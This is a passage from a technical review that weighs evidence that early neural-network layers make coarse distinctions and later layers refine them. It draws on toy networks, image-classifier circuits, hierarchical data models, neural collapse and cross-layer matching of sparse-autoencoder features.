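Claim B is the empirical claim that early layers of trained networks make coarse distinctions and later layers refine or combine them. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and from toy problems small enough to draw, such as the star network from the first section.

### The star polygon

Walker and colleagues' star network has only two inputs, so we can see every boundary in full rather than just a slice of it. Its second hidden layer marked off three sectors outside the star, and its third traced the edges of the whole polygon.

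Part of this difference comes from where each layer's boundaries can bend in the input space. A second-layer boundary can bend only where it crosses a first-layer boundary, whereas a third-layer boundary can also bend where it crosses a second-layer one, so a single third-layer unit can follow more corners of the star. Later layers therefore have more freedom to form detailed outlines, and the trained star network used that freedom. Sattelberg and colleagues also found, in simple networks with two inputs, that the structure of the early layers affects what later layers do.

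Walker and colleagues then sampled points along the star's edges and computed the centroid of the whole network at each point (the sum of the Jacobian's rows). Before training, the centroids were arranged much like the points themselves. During training, they moved until centroids from different edges lay along different lines, which were recognisable well before the centroids stopped moving.

We can learn less about the layers from these lines than it seems. The network has a single output, so its centroid is the gradient of that output. Along an edge the network has learned, the output stays at the threshold between "inside" and "outside", so the gradient must be perpendicular to the edge. This is true of any network that solves the task, including one with a single hidden layer, so the centroids of the whole network would separate the edges by orientation whichever layer had found them.

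The researchers replaced the ReLUs with GELU, a smooth alternative, which hardly changed the structure of the centroids. They then plotted the centroids of the second layer alone using t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. These centroids formed clusters that matched the three outer sectors. However, the two plots sort the points differently, one by edge and the other by sector, so we can't tell whether the second layer's centroids would also have separated the edges. An untrained second layer might produce similar clusters, because points in the same sector are close together in the plane and even the untrained network's centroids mirrored the points' positions.

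Walker and colleagues also removed units from the third layer and measured how far nearby centroids moved, as in their GPT-2 experiment, but at each point of a grid. The heatmap showed an effect along the polygon's entire outline, which agrees with the drawing of the third layer's boundaries.

The pattern doesn't depend on one shape or one nonlinearity. The researchers repeated some of these analyses with a bowtie and a Reuleaux shape, whose sides are circular arcs, and report the same patterns. The Reuleaux shape is the harder case because the direction perpendicular to each side changes gradually along it, so the boundaries there can be only roughly parallel. They also trained a network on the star with GELU from the start, then swapped in ReLU to draw its boundaries. The boundaries again ran along the edges, and the centroids again formed lines.

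We don't know how large or reliable the difference between the layers is, because Walker and colleagues give no effect sizes or results from repeated training runs. They also don't give the networks' widths, which matter because a layer with fewer units than the star has edges can't give every edge its own unit. A simple way to measure the difference would be to compute, for each layer, the share of the polygon's outline that lies close to one of that layer's boundaries, averaged over many runs.

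The drawings also don't show whether a layer's features depend on its distance from the input or its closeness to the output. The third layer is both further from the input and nearer to the output than the second, and layers near the output have to mark the edges because the final score must change there. We could test the two explanations by training networks with three, four, five and six hidden layers. Distance from the input would explain the coarse sectors if they always appeared in the second layer, and closeness to the output would explain them if they moved to later layers as the network got deeper.

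### Aircraft windows

The aircraft example from the first section extends the argument to a real image model, a Swin-B vision transformer that other researchers had trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. The aircraft's windows were visible in the centroids of the whole network but not in those of the run that stopped at a hidden layer. Walker and colleagues therefore conclude that the windows are a feature of the later layers.

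Both runs start at the image, so the second contains the first. This is a comparison for claim A, that a larger sub-network gives finer features, and the step from there to claim B can fail. Let $w$ stand for how strongly windows appear in the image and $b$ for how strongly the aircraft's body appears, and suppose the hidden layer has two outputs:

$$h_1 = w, \qquad h_2 = b - w.$$

The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is $b$, so the centroid up to the hidden layer shows only the body. If the network's output is $2h_1 + h_2 = w + b$, the centroid of the whole network also shows the windows. But the hidden layer had already detected the windows, and the last step only changed the weights in the sum. We would have to look at each hidden output separately, in many photographs, to find which layer of Swin-B first detects windows.

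### Low and high frequencies

A curve can also be coarse or fine, depending on how quickly it varies. Homma and Ohkubo (2025), in *Neural network initialization with nonlinear characteristics and information on hierarchical features*, trained a fully connected network to reproduce the wave $\sin(4\pi x)$. The network had four hidden layers of 128 units and used a sine as its nonlinearity. They applied the output layer's weights directly to each hidden layer to see what that layer had computed. The resulting curves grew more complex from layer 1 to layer 3, and the curve from layer 4 matched the target. They conclude that early layers learn the low frequencies, as other researchers had reported for convolutional networks.

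The output weights belong to the units of layer 4, so applying them to layer 1 gives a curve that is an arbitrary mixture of that layer's units. If we renumber the units of layer 1 and reorder the weights that read from them to match, the network computes the same function, but the curve changes. The curve therefore shows roughly how quickly the units vary, but not what the layer contributes to the answer.

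Stacked sines also produce higher frequencies without any training. If one layer computes $\sin\theta$ and the next computes $\sin(2\sin\theta)$, the second is

$$\sin(2\sin\theta) \approx 1.15\sin\theta + 0.26\sin 3\theta + 0.01\sin 5\theta,$$

which includes a wave three times as fast with about a fifth of the main wave's height. An untrained network would therefore show some of the same order, and we need that comparison before we credit training with it. The task doesn't require the order either, since a single first-layer unit with a weight of $4\pi$ fits the target exactly.

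Homma and Ohkubo then built the order into networks, which is a stronger test of whether it is useful. They used a method that sets each hidden unit's weights from a pair of training examples and then fits only the output layer. With the S-shaped nonlinearity tanh, a unit outputs $\tanh(-s/2)$ for one example and $\tanh(s/2)$ for the other, where $s$ is a scale factor. At $s = \ln 3$, these outputs are −0.5 and 0.5. If $s$ is much smaller, both examples fall on the nearly straight middle of the curve, and the layer is almost linear. If $s$ is larger, the unit responds sharply to small differences.

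Raising $s$ from layer to layer gave better results than conventional initialisation on a one-dimensional curve and on handwritten digits. So a coarse-to-fine order can help, at least when the hidden layers are not trained further. These results don't show whether gradient training produces this order on its own.

### Broad and narrow classes

The best evidence for claim B comes from real photographs with nested classes. In Alsallakh and colleagues' linear-classifier experiment, early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the output layer did, but separating narrow groups required deeper layers.

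The first half of this result is weaker than the second, the gain on narrow groups, because deeper layers have little room to improve on broad groups. An answer counts as correct for a group if it names any class in the group, so mistaking one terrier for another doesn't count as an error when the group is broad. The researchers found that over 98% of the mistakes of several pretrained classifiers stayed within natural objects or within artefacts, so almost every answer was on the right side of that division.

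Alsallakh and colleagues also ranked GoogLeNet's single units, and only a later layer had units specific to wheeled vehicles. Each unit's score for a group $G$ was

$$R_G = \frac{\text{lower quartile of its responses to images in } G}{\text{upper quartile of its responses to all other images}}.$$

If the score is above 1, at least three quarters of the group's images produce a stronger response than three quarters of the other images. Some of the later units that responded to vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, because they detected a pose that the two groups share. No unit stood out for the group "devices". Later units are therefore generally more specific, but they don't follow the class hierarchy closely.

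The researchers then imposed this coarse-to-fine order on AlexNet, an older image classifier. During training, they attached extra outputs to its convolutional layers. They trained the first layer's output to sort images into three broad groups, and each later layer's output to sort them into more groups. They removed these outputs afterwards, so the final network was no larger than the original. The right class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.0% of images, down from 19.6%.

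This is a large gain, but the class hierarchy may not account for all of it. The extra outputs also send a training signal directly to early layers that otherwise receive only a weak one, as the researchers acknowledge. A fair control would attach the same outputs but assign the classes to groups at random, or use the broad and narrow groups in reverse order.

Newer architectures show a related trend. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labelled the units of several vision transformers with the concepts they respond to. In the first layer of one model, 19 units were labelled "green", whereas in later layers a label usually appeared only once or twice. Labels for objects and organisms were uncommon in the early layers but dominated the late ones.

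The training task also affects where concepts appear. In DINOv2, the number of different concepts fell slightly over the early layers and rose sharply in the last. In MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of images, almost half the units in the middle layers responded to textures and materials. These concept labels are also a looser test of claim B than nested classes, because "green" is a different kind of concept from "terrier", not a broader one.

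### Where the boundaries gather

Counting regions gives a more complicated answer. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked how close the boundaries are to the data throughout training. They placed 50 points at a distance of 0.005 from an image, passed them through the network, and counted the units in each layer that were on for some points and off for others. Each of these units has a boundary that cuts through the image's immediate neighbourhood.

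In one experiment, a network with four layers of 200 units learned to classify 1,000 handwritten digits. The density of boundaries around the images fell at first, rose as the network fitted its training data, and began to fall again after about 10,000 of the 100,000 training steps. At around the same time, the network started to resist small input changes designed to cause errors. On a plane drawn through three training images, the researchers saw that the boundaries had gathered along the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They call this region migration. The boundaries had not simply spread out, because their density also fell around random points.

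For a similar network with larger starting weights, they counted the regions in four windows of equal area:

| Window | Regions |
|---|---|
| On the decision boundary | 123,156 and 88,362 |
| Away from the decision boundary | 33,273 and 32,018 |

On average, the windows on the decision boundary held about three times as many regions.

The researchers also drew each layer's boundaries separately in a six-layer network. The deeper layers contributed more to the concentration along the decision boundary and left large regions around the training images. The researchers attribute this to the preceding layers, which allow a deep unit's boundary to occupy a small part of the input space, whereas first-layer boundaries run straight across it.

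They saw a similar arrangement in a small 12-layer language model trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Late in training, the boundaries lay away from the three training points they examined, especially in the deeper layers.

Whether claim B holds for regions therefore depends on where we look. The later layers make many cuts along the decision boundary but few around a typical training image. Patel and Montúfar note that networks whose region count drops in this way tend to be nearly piecewise constant, with output that is almost flat over large areas and changes steeply between them. This suits classification, where there is no benefit in treating two photographs of the same class differently. Black and colleagues likewise found that boundaries are sparser within classes than between them, and that this difference is larger in later layers.

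Region migration largely disappeared when Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation, which keeps each unit's boundary close to the data. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation, trained on the full ImageNet dataset, the density of regions around test images kept rising. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, so region migration may not occur in them. Patel and Montúfar also point out that some networks' regions hardly change during training. In those networks, any difference in how early and late layers divide the input must come mostly from the starting weights.

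### Order across layers and order during training

"Coarse first, fine later" can describe the layers of a finished network or the stages of its training, and these are different claims. A network with one hidden layer may learn broad distinctions before narrow ones, but it has no sequence of hidden layers to compare. Homma and Ohkubo's networks have coarse early layers and fine later ones without step-by-step training of the hidden layers. Homma and Ohkubo distinguish this result from the frequency principle, which is that networks learn low frequencies early in training.

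The two orders are easy to confuse because they can occur together. After one pass through the training data, AlexNet already separated natural objects from artefacts, and after the second, subgroups began to appear. By the end, its remaining mistakes were mostly within narrow groups. Alsallakh and colleagues also found that the early layers settled during the first two passes and the deeper layers later. This early settling could be why the network learns broad groups first, or it could happen because broad groups are easy to learn. The linear classifiers on individual layers are better evidence for claim B because they compare layers directly.

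| Study | Across layers | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Alsallakh and colleagues | broad groups readable early, narrow groups deeper | broad groups first, narrow groups later |
| Homma and Ohkubo | curves grow more complex | not the subject of the experiment |
| Humayun and colleagues | deeper layers cut more along the decision boundary | boundaries gather around the data, then leave |
| Hanin and Rolnick | not compared | number of regions dips slightly, then recovers |

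The two orders can even be opposite. Hanin and Rolnick found that the number of regions dipped early in training and then recovered, which fits the idea that networks become finer as they train. But the much longer experiments of Humayun and colleagues ended with coarser regions around the data.

Their layer-by-layer measurements also show that, while the network was fitting its training data, boundaries were denser around the training images than around test images. This difference was clear in the shallow layers but negligible in the deeper ones. During this period, the boundaries specific to individual training images were therefore in the early layers, the reverse of what claim B would suggest.

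The timing also depends on the training method. In their work on GrokAlign, Walker and colleagues penalized large Jacobians at the training images. Their networks became accurate on new data and robust much sooner than networks trained with weight decay, a more common penalty. A network might therefore look coarse at a given step under one training method and fine at the same step under another.

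### How far claim B holds

Claim B has good support for image classifiers trained on many nested classes, if "fine" means narrow concepts and we test each layer with a linear classifier. Drawings of toy networks are consistent with the claim, but they lack the controls to rule out simpler explanations. For regions, the claim holds near the decision boundary of some networks trained without batch normalisation.

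Even for classes, the finest distinctions don't always appear in the last layers. Alsallakh and colleagues found that GoogLeNet did worse than the shallower AlexNet on a few classes, such as "ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar". A linear classifier on GoogLeNet's intermediate layers recognised images of these classes better than the network's own output did. The researchers suggest that such classes consist of simple features and gain nothing from further layers. The layer where a distinction appears therefore depends on how hard it is to compute as well as on how narrow the class is.

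A model can also contain distinctions that don't appear in its answers. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) examines Qwen-2.5VL-7B, a language model that accepts images. It trained linear classifiers on the outputs of the image encoder, the component that connects the encoder to the language model, and the language model's last layer. On plant photographs, the model's own answers fell further behind these classifiers as the categories became narrower. The classifiers reached 65% accuracy on the 4,271 narrowest categories. They had learned from ten labelled photographs per category, which may explain part of their advantage. Still, much of the fine information was already available before the language model's first layer, so its layers weren't needed to create it.

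Other information is easiest to read from the middle layers of a network. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained linear classifiers and predictors on each layer of a vision transformer that had learned only to classify images. Boundaries between neighbouring parts of an image were easiest to read at layers 5 and 6, and distance from the camera at layer 8. Both became much harder to read at the final layer. Networks with random weights didn't show these patterns, so training had produced them. Removing the single direction that the predictor used to estimate distance increased its error by up to 165%, while removing any other direction changed the error by less than 1%. Naming objects requires little information about exact distances, so the final layer can lose it even when the middle layers represent distance finely.

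## When early layers hold the fine detail

In the best-known account of image classifiers, early layers detect edges and small textures, and later layers detect parts and whole objects. If "fine" means spatial detail, this is the reverse of claim B. Some of the evidence is unusually direct, because researchers have traced how individual weights connect part detectors to object detectors.

### From edges to objects

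In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs. Each kind of unit in a convolutional layer responds to the same pattern at every position in the image, and its responses form a grid called a feature map. To see what had caused one response, the researchers set every other response in the layer to zero and ran the network backwards to the pixels. They returned each pooled value to its original position, removed negative values and applied each layer's weights in reverse.

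They did this for the nine strongest responses of randomly chosen feature maps. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had maps for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 for whole objects in different poses. The nine photographs for one layer-5 map seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that the map responded to the grass in the background.

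As in InceptionV1, the grid becomes coarser with depth, from 55 by 55 positions in layer 1 to 6 by 6 in layer 5, while the number of feature maps grows from 96 to 256. Zeiler and Fergus also shifted, scaled and rotated five photographs. Small changes had a large effect on layer 1's activations and a much weaker one on layer 7's. The network's output was stable when they shifted or scaled the image, but usually not when they rotated it.

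The reconstructions are weaker evidence than they look, because they reuse the positions of the strongest responses in a particular photograph and so resemble pieces of it. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) notes that they tend to emphasise edges, and that methods which work from the network alone don't necessarily show edge detectors in the lower layers. But Zeiler and Fergus checked some of their reconstructions by covering parts of the photograph with a grey square. The feature map's activity dropped sharply when the square hid the structure shown in the reconstruction.

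### A car detector built from parts

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied the weights of InceptionV1. They call a group of features and the weights that connect them a "circuit". One circuit ends in a car-detecting unit in layer mixed4c, which takes input from units in earlier layers that respond to windows and wheels. A reader's summary, *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, also lists car bodies among the inputs.

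Each of these part detectors produces a feature map. The car unit covers a small patch of the maps and has a separate weight for each detector at each position in the patch. When a part appears in a given position, a positive weight raises the car unit's sum and a negative weight lowers it. The unit responds to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom.

A simplified version with made-up weights shows how this works. Let $w$, $b$ and $r$ be the responses of the window, body and wheel detectors, each either 0 or 1. The car unit computes

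$$\max\{2w_{\text{top}} - w_{\text{bottom}} + b + 2r_{\text{bottom}} - r_{\text{top}} - 4,\ 0\}.$$

| Contents of the patch | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Windows above, body, wheels below | 2 + 1 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 1 |
| The same car upside down | −1 + 1 − 1 − 4 = −5 | 0 |
| A bicycle (wheels below, nothing else) | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 |
| A car whose wheels are hidden in tall grass | 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 | 0 |

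The bias of −4 makes the unit behave like a logical AND, because no single part is enough to switch it on. Real detectors give graded responses, so the AND is soft. If a half-hidden wheel produces a response of 0.6, the sum is 0.2 and the car unit responds weakly. The layer applies the same weights everywhere, so the car can be anywhere in the photograph, but its parts must be in the right arrangement.

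Another circuit in InceptionV1 recognises dog heads. Over several layers, the network has separate units for heads facing left and right, and each group inhibits the other. A later unit responds to both. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases", and it works like a logical OR. They were surprised that training had produced it, since a unit that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler.

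The car circuit combines parts that have to occur together, while the last step of the dog circuit merges alternatives that mean the same thing. Merging discards detail, because the final dog unit responds similarly whichever way the head faces.

### What later work confirmed and revised

If a circuit works as described, changing it should change the network's answers in a predictable way. In the talk slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that removing the unit for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a small program the team wrote to fill in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, ending in artificial curve detectors. This reconstruction came close to the trained units.

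There is less evidence for later layers. Olah estimates that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in several other image classifiers, but they describe their evidence that networks share features and circuits as anecdotal.

Later research supports the role of negative weights. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) studied images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit an InceptionV1 feature at the same time. Without the negative weights, the feature would respond to these images by mistake. For the simplified car unit, a patch with windows both above and below would be one such image. The extra windows reduce the sum from 1 to 0, and without their negative weight the unit would still activate.

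The idea that each feature has its own unit needed more revision, and *Zoom In* had already reported a counterexample. In the layer after InceptionV1's car detector, the car feature is spread over several units that mainly detect dogs, with no unit for cars alone. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can still distinguish them.

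*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) describes a related arrangement in small networks trained on logical formulas. Several units computed the same soft AND and together encoded the feature. Different features shared some of their units, so a single unit could seem to have several unrelated meanings. Most of these networks had only one hidden layer, so we don't know how far the result applies to image classifiers. But it shows that a network can combine parts into a larger feature without giving that feature a unit of its own.

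### Merging interchangeable parts

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces an artificial task, the Random Hierarchy Model, to study how networks combine and merge parts. Each class has $m$ spellings, each a group of $s$ high-level symbols. Each high-level symbol has $m$ spellings in lower-level symbols, and so on for $L$ levels. Alternative spellings of the same symbol are called synonyms. The researchers choose the spellings at random, but no group can spell two different symbols.

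A tiny instance has two classes, X and Y, with two levels and two spellings per symbol:

| Symbol | Spellings |
|---|---|
| X | AB or BC |
| Y | CA or BA |
| A | ab or ba |
| B | aa or bb |
| C | ac or ca |

The network receives only four lowercase letters and has to predict the class. There are 16 valid inputs, eight for each class. The inputs "abaa" and "babb" differ in every letter, but both spell AB and so belong to X. The inputs "aaac" and "aaab" differ in only one letter but belong to different classes.

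No single unit that reads the letters can give one value to both spellings of A and a different value to both spellings of B. Together, "ab" and "ba" use each letter once in each position, and so do "aa" and "bb". So for any choice of weights, the two weighted sums for A have the same total as the two for B, and applying ReLU doesn't help.

Three layers are enough to solve the task. Write $a_1$ for a number that is 1 if the first letter is "a" and 0 otherwise, and similarly for the other letters and positions. Layer 1 has one unit for each valid pair in each half of the input, for example

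$$\text{ab}_{\text{left}} = \max\{a_1 + b_2 - 1,\ 0\}.$$

Layer 2 adds up synonyms and combines the two halves:

$$\text{AB} = \max\{(\text{ab}_{\text{left}} + \text{ba}_{\text{left}}) + (\text{aa}_{\text{right}} + \text{bb}_{\text{right}}) - 1,\ 0\}.$$

Layer 3 computes X as AB + BC, and Y as CA + BA. If we replace "abaa" with "babb", two units in layer 1 turn off and two others turn on, but layer 2 doesn't change. If we replace AB with BC, layer 2 changes but the output stays the same. Each layer merges synonyms that the previous layer represented separately.

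Cagnetta and colleagues found the same arrangement in trained networks. They measured how strongly layer $k$ reacts to swaps of synonyms at level $l$, where level 1 is the lowest:

$$S_{k,l} = \frac{\text{average of } \|f_k(x) - f_k(P_l x)\|^2}{\text{average of } \|f_k(x) - f_k(y)\|^2}.$$

Here $f_k$ gives the activations of layer $k$, $P_l x$ is the input $x$ after the swaps, and $y$ is an unrelated input. A value near 1 means the swap changes the layer about as much as an unrelated input would, and a value near 0 means the swap hardly changes it. With enough training examples, layers $l + 1$ and later became insensitive to level-$l$ swaps, as in the hand-built network. The number of examples needed was about the same for every level.

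### How many examples this takes

A convolutional network with $L + 1$ layers needs about

$$P^* \approx n_c m^L$$

training examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes. The total number of valid inputs is far larger:

$$P_{\max} = n_c m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}, \qquad d = s^L,$$

where $d$ is the length of the input. For eight classes, eight spellings per symbol, groups of two and three levels, there are 16,777,216 valid inputs, but the formula gives only 4,096 training examples. It is an approximation for large $m$, so it isn't meaningful for the 16-input example.

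The formula comes from working out when synonymous groups can be identified from the training data. In the tiny instance, an input that starts with "ab" or "ba" always belongs to X. One that starts with "aa" or "bb" belongs to X half the time, and one that starts with "ac" or "ca" never does. Synonyms therefore have the same class statistics, and a network can use these to find them if it has enough examples.

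In general, a class can produce a group at a given position through $m^L$ sequences of choices, which are divided among $mv$ possible groups, where $v$ is the number of symbols at each level. The rules are random, so group frequencies vary by a relative amount of about $(m^L/mv)^{-1/2}$, which is the signal. Of $P$ training examples, about $P/(n_c m v)$ belong to a given class and contain a given group at that position, so the relative sampling error is about $(P/(n_c m v))^{-1/2}$. The signal equals the error when $P = n_c m^L$.

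Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula by training networks on tasks with different numbers of levels, symbols and synonyms. They counted a task as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of that of random guessing. The number of examples needed matched the formula closely. Two-layer fully connected networks needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs, and so did deep networks trained so that their hidden layers hardly changed.

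The researchers also removed the clues by making every group equally common in every class. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on over 90% of all inputs. A network with the right layers can therefore learn to merge synonyms only if the class labels carry some information about which groups belong together.

In the artificial task, a group always has the same meaning, but a dark disc in a photograph could be a wheel or a dog's nose. Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They had to guess the number of levels (three) and synonyms (between five and fifteen). The formula then gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need, but the range is wide.

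*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) provides a more independent test. Favero used similar hierarchies to study diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The theory predicted a sudden change at a certain point in this process, and he confirmed it for images and text. This suggests that natural data have some hierarchical structure, but it doesn't show which layer of a classifier merges which parts.

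### How much detail survives within a class

Merging can go furthest in the last hidden layer. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training images. The last-layer activations of each class moved closer to their average. The class averages, measured from the average of all classes, also approached equal lengths and equal angles from one another. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$, which gives an angle of 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.

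In what researchers call neural collapse, the output layer's weight vector for each class also lines up with that class's average, and the network picks the class whose average is nearest. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), the equal angles are possible only if the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions in the layer.

A common measure of how far each class has contracted is

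$$\text{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^\dagger\big),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ describes the spread of activations within classes, $\Sigma_B$ describes the spread of the class averages, and † denotes the pseudoinverse, which plays the role of division. The measure approaches zero during collapse. It would be easy to conclude that the last layer has then lost every distinction within a class.

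Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs of unrelated classes, such as "airplane and dog" and "cat and ship". They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on these five labels until its activations formed five tight clusters. Inside each cluster, they found two smaller ones that matched the original classes. They used a clustering program to split each of the five groups in two, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten labels. The classifier reached 93% accuracy on new images, which made it nearly as accurate as a network trained with the original ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

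Classes can collapse while fine detail survives, because NC₁ measures the variance within classes relative to the variance between them. Suppose two classes lie at −5 and 5 on a line, and each has two subclasses 0.05 on either side of its centre. The variance within the classes is then about one ten-thousandth of the variance between them. But if the images of each subclass are scattered by only 0.01, a simple threshold still separates the subclasses almost perfectly.

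A network keeps more detail within a class when the subclasses look more different. Yang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on 20 natural groups from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Bicycles and motorcycles became mixed together, as did crabs and lobsters, but buses and trains stayed separate from bicycles. When the researchers grouped classes at random, the subclasses stayed much better separated. DenseNet, another image classifier, also kept detail within classes, but VGG didn't, and the amount of detail depended on the training settings.

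These results limit what we can conclude from the best evidence for claim B, in which narrow groups became easier to separate in deeper layers. Those networks were trained with labels for the narrow groups. If a network is trained only on the label "two-wheeler", its last layer may well mix bicycles and motorcycles, even if they were separable in an earlier layer.

### One photograph, two orders

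Spatial detail can fade while distinctions between classes become sharper, as an experiment with a photograph of a pomeranian and a ball shows. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the network's classification at each position. The classification was "pomeranian" for most positions, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible.

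We can compare this with shifting the whole photograph by a few pixels. Zeiler and Fergus measured the effect of shifts on a set of five photographs, so the middle column assumes that the pomeranian behaves like those:

| | Shift by a few pixels | Grey square over the face |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of layer 1 | change a great deal | change only around the square |
| Activations of later layers | change much less | the map for the dog's face becomes much weaker |
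| Answer | stays the same | changes to "tennis ball" |

The later layers have lost much of the information about exactly where the dog is, which is irrelevant to its breed, but they still react strongly when the evidence for the breed disappears. In this sense, they represent position more coarsely than layer 1 does and classes more finely.

The combined activation pattern of all the layers still records the shift if any first-layer unit switches. The hand-built letter network shows the difference exactly. For its 16 inputs, the number of distinct results is:

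| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of this layer alone | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Activation patterns from layer 1 up to this layer | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In any network, the top row can never rise and the bottom row can never fall. Here the bottom row stays at 16 because layer 1 already separates all the inputs. Layers 2 and 3 can still add boundaries elsewhere in the input space.

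Ideally, these new boundaries would lie where the answer has to change, as they did along the edges of the star polygon. For the pomeranian, they would separate the versions with a visible face from those with a covered one. The refinement theorem doesn't guarantee this, but the region-migration experiments showed it in some networks without batch normalisation.

Zeiler and Fergus found a hint of the same trade-off within a dog's face. They covered the left eye, the right eye or the nose in five photographs of dogs and measured how consistently the activations changed across dogs. Lower scores mean more consistent changes. In layer 5, the scores were 0.067 to 0.079 for these parts and 0.107 for random places. In layer 7, they were about 0.069 for the parts and 0.073 for random places, a difference smaller than the margin of error. The researchers' suggestion that the upper layers may be distinguishing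 breeds instead of matching parts remains a guess, because they tested only five dogs.

### Differences of wording and differences of fact

The claims that deeper layers are coarser and that longer runs of layers are finer may both fit every measurement. The first may describe the activations of a single layer, and the second the combined pattern of all the layers up to it. The textbook picture and claim B can also both be right, because they use "fine" in different senses.

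Some disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers doubt networks recognise objects from their parts at all, and think they rely mainly on texture. It is also hard to tell an object detector from a detector for a texture that usually accompanies the object. The car circuit is good evidence that one unit in one network detects cars from their parts, but it doesn't show how much of the network works this way. ResNet and VGG also gave different results, so we don't know how much detail the last layers of a given network keep within a class.

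A useful experiment would apply the sensitivity measure of Cagnetta and colleagues to real photographs. For each layer, we could compare how much the activations change when we shift a terrier by a few pixels and when we replace it with another breed of terrier in the same pose. If the two orders fit together as they seem to for the pomeranian, the effect of the shift should fall with depth relative to the effect of changing the breed. Repeating the experiment with a network that had learned only the label "dog" would show how much of this depends on the labels. In that network, the effect of changing the breed should also fade in the last layers if similar breeds behave like bicycles and motorcycles in CIFAR-100.

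## Analysing several layers at once in language models

Researchers usually list a language model's features by training a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer. Doing this for every layer of a 26-layer model produces 26 separate lists. An entry for legal language might be number 412 in one list and number 9,030 in the next, and nothing in the training links the two. So we have to match entries across the lists before we can ask whether a feature becomes finer from layer to layer.

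### Matching one layer's features to the next

From an activation vector $x$, a sparse autoencoder computes a list of strengths $f$, most of them zero, and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each dictionary entry has a row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when it is active, and a column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

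In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched entries between different layers of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. Their method, SAE Match, compares only the weights, so it needs no text. It looks for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total squared distance between paired weights, the same kind of problem as assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost.

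In these autoencoders, an entry stays at zero until its sum passes a learned threshold $\theta$, and the thresholds grow with the size of the model's activations. The researchers therefore "fold" the thresholds into the weights before matching, by dividing each entry's encoder weights by $\theta$ and multiplying its decoder column by $\theta$. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged but makes the column's length reflect the size of the entry's contribution.

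Folding can change which entries match. Suppose an entry has the direction (1, 0) and threshold 2, and the next layer offers two candidates:

| Candidate | Direction | Threshold | Squared distance without folding | Squared distance with folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Q | (0.8, 0.6) | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Folding changes our choice from P, which has exactly the same direction, to Q, whose contribution is closer in size. Balagansky and colleagues had another language model compare written descriptions of the paired entries and label each pair "same", "maybe" or "different", and found that folding gave better matches.

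In the first layers, almost no pair was labelled "same", and the share of such pairs began to rise only after layer 10. The researchers also matched layers 10, 12 and 20 with all the layers after them. The similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

The researchers attribute the failure in the early layers mainly to unequal sparsity. All the dictionaries have about 16,000 entries, but the average number of entries active at once jumps from 59 in layer 3 to 125 in layer 4. When the researchers chose dictionaries with more similar averages, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations better. However, the averages for layers 5 to 10 were close together, between 68 and 77, so unequal sparsity can't explain the poor matches there. The researchers also suggest that entries in the early layers respond to mixtures of unrelated things, which makes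 their descriptions hard to compare.

Balagansky and colleagues also skipped a layer and used the matched features to reconstruct what it would have produced. From layer 10 on, this hardly harmed the model's predictions. But passing on the previous layer's reconstruction without matching eventually worked about as well, so the test mainly shows that neighbouring layers have similar activations.

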